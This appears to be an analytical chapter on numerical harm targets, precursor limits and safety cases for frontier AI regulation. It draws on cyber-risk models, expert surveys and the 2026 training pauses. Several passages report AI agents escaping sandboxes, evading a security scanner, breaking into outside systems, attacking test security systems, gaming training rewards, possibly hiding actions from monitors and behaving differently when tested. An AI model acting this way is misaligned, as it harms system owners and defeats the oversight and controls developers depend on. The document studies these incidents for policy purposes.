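*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six-step method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small firms. The attackers get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. They are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states.

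The first step is to choose the scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method gives about 560 possibilities, so the researchers kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to become worse with AI. In the second step they broke each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages, such as getting in, running the malicious software and spreading through the network. The researchers assume that the attack fails if any stage fails, so they multiply the probabilities of success at each stage to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds. They estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the previous stage succeeded.

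An invented example shows how the factors combine. If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 75, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success to $250,000. The expected damage rises to $67.5 million a year, more than three times as much, although no single factor has risen by more than half.

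The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers used past incidents, police and industry data, and a review by a security expert. Good data are scarce because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet.

In the fourth step they chose two tests of AI ability as key risk indicators: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures damage, so the fifth step is to ask experts how a model's results on these tests would change each factor. For instance, the experts might estimate how likely attackers would be to get into a firm's network with an AI system that could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty.

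For the ransomware scenario, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, giving up to 50 questions, but the researchers skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and answered again.

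The last step is a computer simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of estimates for the expected yearly damage in dollars at each level of AI ability.

A few of the experts' estimates were so high that they pulled the average above the middle half of the estimates. A harm target would therefore have to state whether it limits the average or the median.

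The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same questions in the roles of five invented security experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%, and the resulting estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had only the language model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

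According to those estimates, AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the high values that had raised the average. Murray and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not forecasts, and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

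A regulator could not yet hold a developer to such a figure. It is imprecise, and expected damage doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The researchers acknowledge that rare, extremely costly attacks need separate modelling. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so the results don't reflect the effect of a developer's safeguards. The nine scenarios don't cover all cyberattacks, and because they all begin with a human attacker, they leave out break-ins by AI agents acting on their own, as happened in 2026.

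Murray and colleagues explain how a regulator could allow for this last gap. The regulator would work out what share of a broader category each scenario represents and give the scenario that share of the overall limit. If the limit for all AI-assisted cybercrime were $10 billion a year and one scenario represented 5% of that crime, the scenario's limit would be $500 million. Developers would then need enough safeguards to keep the scenario's estimated harm below that figure.

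### Whether events can test the estimate

For common crimes like ransomware, researchers can check the model's predictions against actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, the researchers have good reason to review it. A harm target for frequent, moderate harms could therefore work much like a limit on road deaths.

Counting past harm isn't a practical way to check a target for catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that a developer causes a catastrophe less than once every 10,000 years, someone would have to observe about 30,000 years without one. Ten similar developers could pool their records and finish in 3,000 years, if their models stayed the same throughout.

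Researchers can still check parts of the estimate. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for those three, and he objected to all of the falsified ones. This suggests that a careful reviewer notices bad errors, at least in a field with many past attacks to compare. But the test used only one reviewer, and he could not have detected an error that he and the researchers shared.

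Experts can also estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 types of AI risk. Experts estimated severity only for the types they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

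For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the worst outcome over the next five years to be. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

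| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, it remained above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

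These figures are good evidence of what this group of experts believes. They show which dangers worry the group most and that it expects safeguards to help, although different experts may have imagined different safeguards. They could also support a rough conclusion about a very strict target. A probability of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. The whole industry could meet a target of 1 in 10,000 a year, using the same definition of catastrophe, only if the group's estimate were more than 400 times too high.

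The survey's estimate could be wrong by a lot. The experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of a million, which explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The study's range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities shows how much the group's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far that average might be from the truth.

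Adding up the 24 probabilities also wouldn't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one event could belong to several of the risks. The study didn't include a question about the combined probability.

The figures are even less useful for judging one company, because the experts were estimating the risk from AI as a whole. If a developer halved its own contribution to that risk next year, a repeat of the survey would almost certainly not show it. Someone who believes the uncertainty is too deep for any honest probability would reject the figures altogether.

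### A narrow measure and a missing warning

Critics of harm targets make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that deaths are too narrow a measure of harm. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks for a week might kill few people, and an AI system that permanently escaped its developer's control might not have killed anyone yet. The other is that a harm target gives no warning, because the count stays at zero until the disaster happens.

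A broader measure of harm can deal with the first. SaferAI measures harm from cyberattacks in dollars, and Saeri and colleagues use ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. But it is hard to decide how much of one kind of harm equals a given amount of another. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as thresholds for the same level of severity implies, if taken literally, that one death is as bad as losing $100,000. The thresholds in California's SB 53 imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Still, a legislature could debate and set these values, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads.

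A broader measure doesn't solve the second problem. Suppose one AI agent breaks into a shop's customer database and causes $5 million in losses. Another reaches the controls of a water treatment plant, and an operator happens to notice and disconnects it. Checking the plant's systems costs $50,000. Measured in dollars, the first break-in was a hundred times worse, but the second came much closer to killing people. Counting more kinds of harm would not change this, because the second break-in was alarming for the harm it could have caused but didn't.

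Supporters of harm targets can reply that a developer should count such events and use them to update its estimate of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. If break-ins triple and nothing else changes, the estimated frequency of disaster also triples, and the developer may have to act. But the developer can also argue that its safeguards have improved and each break-in is now only a third as likely to escalate, which would leave the estimate unchanged. A company close to its limit has a strong incentive to make that argument. It may be right, but a catastrophe is unlikely to happen soon enough to test the claim.

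A regulator could try to close this gap by defining loss of control as a harm in itself, so that every hour an agent spends outside its developer's control counts against the target. The regulator would then have a measure that rose before anyone died. But the target would effectively include a precursor limit, and the regulator would still have to decide how many hours to allow.

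## The view that precursors should have limits of their own

People who want separate precursor limits think a regulator should decide openly how many precursors to allow. Break-ins by AI agents, for example, happen before anyone dies, and often enough to count. Suppose a regulator allows each developer five break-ins a year. A developer that averages ten has only about a 7% chance of staying within the limit in any year, so it would usually be identified within twelve months, compared with 30,000 years if the regulator counted catastrophes instead. A more careful developer that averages three would exceed the limit through bad luck about one year in twelve. These figures assume that break-ins are independent and that all of them are noticed.

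A precursor limit is also easier to enforce. The regulator has to establish whether an agent entered a system and whether the owner had agreed to it, not whether better safeguards have cut the probability of escalation by two-thirds. This partly answers the complaint about cost. Making break-ins less likely to escalate may be cheaper than preventing them, but a developer will struggle to prove that escalation has become less likely.

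A harm target alone also lets a developer rely on other people's defences, such as the water company's operators, who never agreed to protect the public from an AI company's mistakes. A precursor limit makes the developer prevent more of the danger on its own. Advisers to the American nuclear regulator wanted a separate goal for core damage for the same reason. A developer can come to depend on one barrier without meaning to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its cyber evaluations, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

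### From a risk tolerance to paired indicators

Precursor limits can be used alongside a harm target. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a harm target, which they call a risk tolerance, and turn it into thresholds for quantities that a developer can measure day to day.

Each key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, is paired with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of jailbreaks they stop. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too. If it can't, the developer must pause development until it can. Setting any two of the three values (the risk tolerance and the two thresholds) determines the third.

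In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must protect it at security level 3, on a scale of how hard a model is to steal, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They don't show the arithmetic, but it can be illustrated with more invented numbers. Suppose that criminals who stole the model would have a 10% chance of causing that much damage. The developer must then keep the probability of theft below 10% a year, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If level 2 leaves a 20% chance of theft each year and level 3 leaves a 5% chance, the developer needs level 3, which brings the risk of such damage down to 0.5% a year.

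Now suppose that the next model scores 90%, and that thieves would have a 50% chance of causing the damage. The developer must then keep the probability of theft below 2% a year. Level 3 is no longer enough for that, so the developer has to reach a higher level or stop.

This calculation contains a precursor limit, because theft of the model is a step on the path to the damage and the risk tolerance implies a maximum probability of theft. But the developer would check its own security level, which describes its defences, rather than count thefts.

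Most of the other indicators in the proposal don't count events either. Campos and colleagues expect the model's capabilities to be the most important risk indicator, and a score on a jailbreak test measures a safeguard under test conditions. Two of their suggestions do count events in real use. One is the monthly number of jailbroken interactions through the developer's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. The other is the number of real-world incidents that show up in the API's logs.

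They add that incidents could trigger new safeguards if the risk estimates made before release turn out to be too optimistic. This is a good reason to count events as well as measure capabilities. Turning a capability score into a risk estimate requires a model of how attacks happen. If that model is wrong, a surprising number of incidents might reveal the error, but a more accurate score won't.

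Campos and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't yet reliably establish the numerical links between capabilities and risk. Nobody could currently show that 60% on Cybench calls for level 3 rather than level 2 or 4. They also think regulators, not companies, should set the risk tolerance, as in aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

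### xAI's ceilings

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has come closest to a numerical limit of this sort. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December of that year, set two conditions for deploying a system. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. xAI developed the first test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed harmless questions with restricted ones. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie. The Future of Life Institute found the same two ceilings in the version from August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

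xAI has since dropped them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable but gives neither number. xAI considers the scale and probability of harm, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement. A serious incident may prompt it to test a model again, but the framework doesn't set a number of incidents that would force it to.

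Even when the ceilings applied, they didn't limit incidents. In its model card for Grok 4, xAI (2025) defined the response rate as the rate at which the model answered queries that it should have refused. This rate is measured on test questions, whereas the frequency of incidents depends on what real users do. If users send 10,000 restricted queries a year and the model answers 5% of them, it gives 500 restricted answers. If they send a million, it gives 50,000 with the same test score. Users can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a user about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

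The rate also depends on how hard the test is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then the company's most capable model for cyberattacks, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. Astra would have exceeded a ceiling of 1 in 20, but OpenAI and xAI used different questions, so the result doesn't show that Astra is less safe than Grok.

In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried it. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe behaviour under test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as xAI noted in its 2025 framework.

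Such rates can still serve as control indicators, because they help a developer see whether a safeguard has improved. But the Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI had not tied its ceilings to any threat scenario or safeguard, so nobody could say how much harm a rate of 1 in 20 would allow, or what xAI should fix if a model exceeded it.

### What a precursor limit has to specify

A complete precursor limit has to specify the event, the unit, the maximum number, who does the counting and what happens if the limit is exceeded. The table shows an illustrative limit, with invented numbers, for agents that enter outside systems without permission.

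| Part of the limit | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent gains access to a computer system without the permission of the system's owner. This covers agents at the developer and at partners that test its unreleased models. |
| Unit | Break-ins per 10 million hours of agent work, and break-ins per year. Each organisation whose systems an agent enters counts once per incident. |
| Number | At most one per 10 million hours, and at most five a year. |
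| Who counts | An outside evaluator with access to the developer's logs, who also takes reports from affected organisations. |
| Breach | The developer stops the type of work that led to the break-ins until the evaluator confirms that it has fixed the cause. |

The event that a limit counts needs a careful definition. In two incidents in 2026, Claude models gained access to real systems from an outside company's test environment. A limit that covered only Anthropic's own computers would not have counted those break-ins.

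The other incident is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company told an agent to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The agent spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It had escaped the sandbox, but it only submitted work to a site that accepts public submissions, so the incident arguably wouldn't count as a break-in under the draft limit. To count such events, a regulator would need a separate limit on escapes.

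The unit of counting also affects what developers have reason to prevent. Under the draft, a hundred agents entering one company's network through the same flaw count as one break-in, while one agent entering a hundred companies counts as a hundred. A regulator more worried about coordinated attacks on a single target might count agents instead.

For smaller developers, the rate sets the limit. A developer whose agents work 20 million hours a year is allowed two break-ins, and one whose agents work 50 million hours is allowed five. Above 50 million hours, the yearly cap keeps the limit at five. That cap would match a harm target of 1 in 10,000 a year only if 1 in 50,000 break-ins led to the severe harm. Nobody has established that figure, so a regulator might instead base the cap on what careful developers can achieve.

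In the draft, an outside evaluator counts break-ins because a developer that counts its own has a reason to find few. Some companies might accept this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes principles for federal legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. They would require companies to report serious incidents publicly and to give independent assessors the same access as employees. A regulator could use both requirements to enforce a precursor limit.

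### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused work because of precursors. The table shows what each paused. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

| Company | What prompted the pause | What stopped | How long | What came before resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | A model built for long tasks got around its sandbox and a security scanner | Internal use of the model | Not stated | New safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour in replayed tasks, and the rest was minor |
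| OpenAI, July and August | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Model runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks for the RL training; other work resumed case by case | Stronger isolation, attacks on its own defences to find weaknesses, and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at cyberattacks | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and smaller training runs to test the safeguards |
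| Anthropic, summer | Claude models took unauthorised actions on the internet during cyber tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | "Briefly" for internal evaluations and several weeks for RL; not stated for external evaluations | Automatic monitoring, stronger sandboxes, and rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests by teams of agents that tried to escape, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

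The first three rows come from OpenAI's posts, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the Anthropic row comes from that company's post of 31 August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement on the September pause. None of these accounts includes a numerical limit on incidents. In each case, after the event had happened, the company judged it serious enough to stop work, and later decided that the company had done enough to start again.

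Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic describes a pause only in the higher-risk RL environments. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covered.

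Anthropic had acted on weaker signs earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to find ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs.

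However, not every pause follows a precursor. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

Without a precursor limit, these companies could decide for themselves how many failures were too many. Someone who opposes such limits could argue that the companies still responded sensibly, because they stopped expensive work although nobody had died, and they could fit the response to what had gone wrong. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and paused again about three weeks later because another model had reached the internet. With no limit in place, it could treat each failure as a separate problem with its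 own repair. The September escape would have counted toward a limit on escapes, but it might not have counted toward the draft limit on break-ins, because reaching the internet doesn't necessarily mean entering someone's system.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under a precursor limit with an outside evaluator, the evaluator would have to verify such repairs before work resumed.

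### When one event is enough

Some people object to counting serious precursors at all. If an agent reaches the controls of a water treatment plant, the developer should act at once, whether it is the first such event that year or the sixth. A limit of five might encourage a developer to treat the first five as acceptable.

These critics would prefer a single-event trigger, a rule that requires action after one event of a defined kind. OpenAI introduced one in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's new monitor is faster but narrower. It blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

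A yearly count can't match that speed, but a trigger is workable only if the response is proportionate to the event. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour in September. Stopping a company's training for two weeks after each one would have in effect ended its training. A workable rule might end the task after a blocked escape, stop similar runs after a break-in, and stop all comparable agents after one reached the controls of a power station.

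Triggers also apply to each event separately, so they don't limit the total. Suppose a developer's agents break into one network a month, and each time the developer stops the run and repairs the flaw within a day. It has obeyed the trigger every time but still had 12 break-ins in a year. If 1 in 10,000 break-ins leads to disaster, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 830 a year. A frequency limit would show that the repairs aren't solving the underlying problem. The two rules therefore work best together, with the trigger governing the immediate response and the limit showing whether the developer's safeguards as a whole are good enough.

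For the rarest precursors, the two rules are almost the same. If a regulator allows one event per decade, a developer that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of an event in any year, while a developer with an event rate ten times higher has a 63% chance. A single event is therefore reason to suspect that the developer is over the limit, and a second event might not occur for years.

A single event can also show that the limit is too loose. Suppose a regulator allows five break-ins a year because it believes 1 in 50,000 leads to disaster. Investigators of the first break-in then find that several safeguards failed for the same reason, and experts raise their estimate to 1 in 5,000. The same harm target would now allow only one break-in every two years, so the regulator should tighten the limit even though the developer has not exceeded it.

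## The view that neither kind of number is ready for use

Sceptics think we know too little to set either kind of target. If a single investigation can cut the permitted number of break-ins tenfold, the original limit can't have been based on much knowledge. A regulator can't enforce a harm target until someone has estimated a probability, or limit the steps towards disaster until someone has identified them. Nobody has a full list of the ways frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn about one may not hold for the next.

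The sceptics disagree about the remedy. Some of them want developers to publish more numbers, not fewer.

### Events that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't yet list the possible AI catastrophes, let alone say how likely they are. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people know which events could happen but not their probabilities. The paper argues that frontier AI also involves radical uncertainty, where people can't even describe all the events that matter.

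They contrast this with new drugs. When a regulator worries that a drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harm. An AI-assisted biological attack is on most lists of AI dangers, but analysts don't know what form one would take or how much damage it would do.

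The same gap affects a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which the total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on the number of catastrophes, the average total loss is again average frequency multiplied by average severity. An analyst who leaves out a kind of catastrophe will underestimate the number of catastrophes and may badly misjudge the size of the losses.

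Incomplete lists also create a bad incentive, because a developer that searches less for paths to catastrophe can report a lower probability. Suppose a regulator requires an estimated probability of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. One developer lists ten paths to catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000, for a total of 1 in 20,000, and passes. A second developer has identical models but searches harder and finds 25 such paths. Its total is 1 in 8,000, so it fails.

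A precursor limit doesn't need this sum, but it covers only the paths someone has listed. Even ordinary engineering faults can be missing from the list. The configuration error that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September was in a system the company had built and could inspect. Paths that run through outside organizations, such as hospitals and banks, are harder to foresee.

Carpenter and colleagues would still use numbers. They propose that teams of writers regularly produce detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, because a federal programme requires them to estimate their losses from imagined attacks. An exercise in 2024 specified the street corner, hour and wind direction for a radioactive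 car bomb in Atlanta.

In each round, the writers would think of some events that no one had imagined before, and someone could then at least try to price them. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because a person who has spent weeks on a vivid story may overestimate how likely it is. A detailed story can also calm exaggerated fears, since an underwriter can see which steps would probably fail.

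They acknowledge that the process can't remove the deep uncertainty. Underwriters would have little more data than the experts SaferAI consulted, and nobody would know when the list was complete. Estimates would also tend to rise as the list grew, even if AI became no more dangerous. A regulator that set a harm target too early could not tell whether a developer had exceeded it because it had been careless or because it had searched better.

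### A guess for everything else

A forecaster can also deal with an incomplete list by adding a category for "anything else" and guessing its probability. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to do this. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views are their own.

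One review covered five companies' frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and compared a developer's task to crossing a minefield. The developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones it can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks try to address the dangers developers can detect, but almost none try to address those they can't yet detect. None states how much risk the company will accept after applying its safeguards.

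Collman and colleagues think the unreasonable confidence is in treating whatever a framework omits as safe. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its framework's commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Elsewhere, it promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues would accept the omission if Anthropic showed that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but they don't accept poor understanding as a reason.

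They also object to how developers interpret test results. A test shows only the least that a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out an ability and a model may hide one. A framework should therefore estimate the chance that developers fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability.

An example with invented numbers shows why detection matters so much. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Tests detect the ability 80% of the time, and the safeguards that the developer then adds work 90% of the time. If the tests miss it, the developer adds no safeguards. The probability of a dangerous model without working safeguards is 10% × (20% + 80% × 10%), or 2.8%. Perfect safeguards would reduce this only to 2%, which is the probability that the model has the ability and the tests miss it.

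Collman and colleagues say developers should publish such estimates even when they are guesses, update them as they learn more, and halt any approach whose risk to society exceeds its expected benefits. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. If a developer understands little, its estimate should have a wide range.

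They agree with the sceptics that developers claim too much knowledge, but their remedy is close to a harm target. They predict that honest estimates would show that the risk is far too high. A company that disagrees could publish its own estimate and reasoning. But a regulator would find such estimates hard to enforce, because two developers with the same evidence could guess 1% and 0.001% for unknown dangers, and neither could prove the other wrong.

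### When the model changes

Even a complete list would go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original safety framework, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Measured rates can change just as abruptly between models. In the hacking tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did, so Sol's rate would have predicted Astra's poorly.

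Short model lifetimes also leave little time to count rare events. Suppose a developer's agents work 20 million hours a year under a limit of one break-in per 10 million hours, and the developer replaces its model every four months. Each model then works less than 7 million hours. A model that breaks into systems at twice the permitted rate has about a 26% chance of being replaced before its first break-in.

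Some evidence carries over from one model to the next because the developer keeps its sandboxes, monitors and staff. A count that covers several models can therefore still show how careful the developer is. But a more capable model tests the same sandbox harder, so a good record with weaker models may give false comfort.

### A safety case instead of a number

The main alternative to a numerical target is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. A safety case suits a new model with no record, because the developer can explain why it expects the model to be safe and where the evidence is lacking.

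*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives an example of an argument that a frontier AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. The argument covers two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and links every control to evidence. A reader who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the step that seems weak. The links between steps matter as much as the evidence. The paper criticises one published template for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack without arguing why that evidence is enough.

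The paper mainly criticizes AI researchers for writing safety cases too late. They tend to test a finished model, find no serious problem and argue that it is safe to release. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not only because of tests. A proper safety case starts when development does and continues until the system is retired.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or reactors.

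卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says that under these guidelines another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

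OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the later stages. A model can move from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. It must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model in sandboxes without live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the systems around it. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

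Neither OpenAI's introductions to the two posts nor the press accounts of them give an acceptable frequency of harm or incidents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds for blocking models that recognise when they are being tested, but gives no figure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but this is a response time rather than a limit on how often the company can tolerate needing the system.

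### What counts as safe enough

Supporters of numerical targets reply that a safety case can't replace a standard, because "safe enough" already refers to one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the phrase to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts that regulators, users and developers must decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. Anthropic thought, in its 2024 sketches of safety cases, that a safety case's conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

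OpenAI expresses its standards in words. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before it deploys a highly capable model. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when it would otherwise create an "unacceptable safety risk". Two honest reviewers of the same safety case could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it meets either standard.

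The claims in a safety case can also imply numbers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations assessing OpenAI's safeguards, will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. A claim that no model has attempted subversion is in effect a precursor limit of zero, and saying that monitors could detect it requires a success rate, because no monitor catches everything.

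A company that states no number still acts as if it had one. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A company that counted the public's losses as its own would release the model only if it put the probability of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. If it released the model without stating a number, outsiders could not tell whether it believed the risk was that low or ignored the public's losses.

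The sceptic can answer that people often make sensible decisions without a probability. Nobody needs to calculate the risk of eating a wild mushroom before leaving it alone. Similarly, OpenAI could cut its training systems off from the live internet without estimating how often a model would misuse the connection. But this works best when the safer choice requires little sacrifice. Once a company has taken the obvious precautions, it still has to decide whether the remaining risk justifies more delay or expense.

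OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These levels would be numerical capability thresholds, so someone would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

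### When a weak number makes things worse

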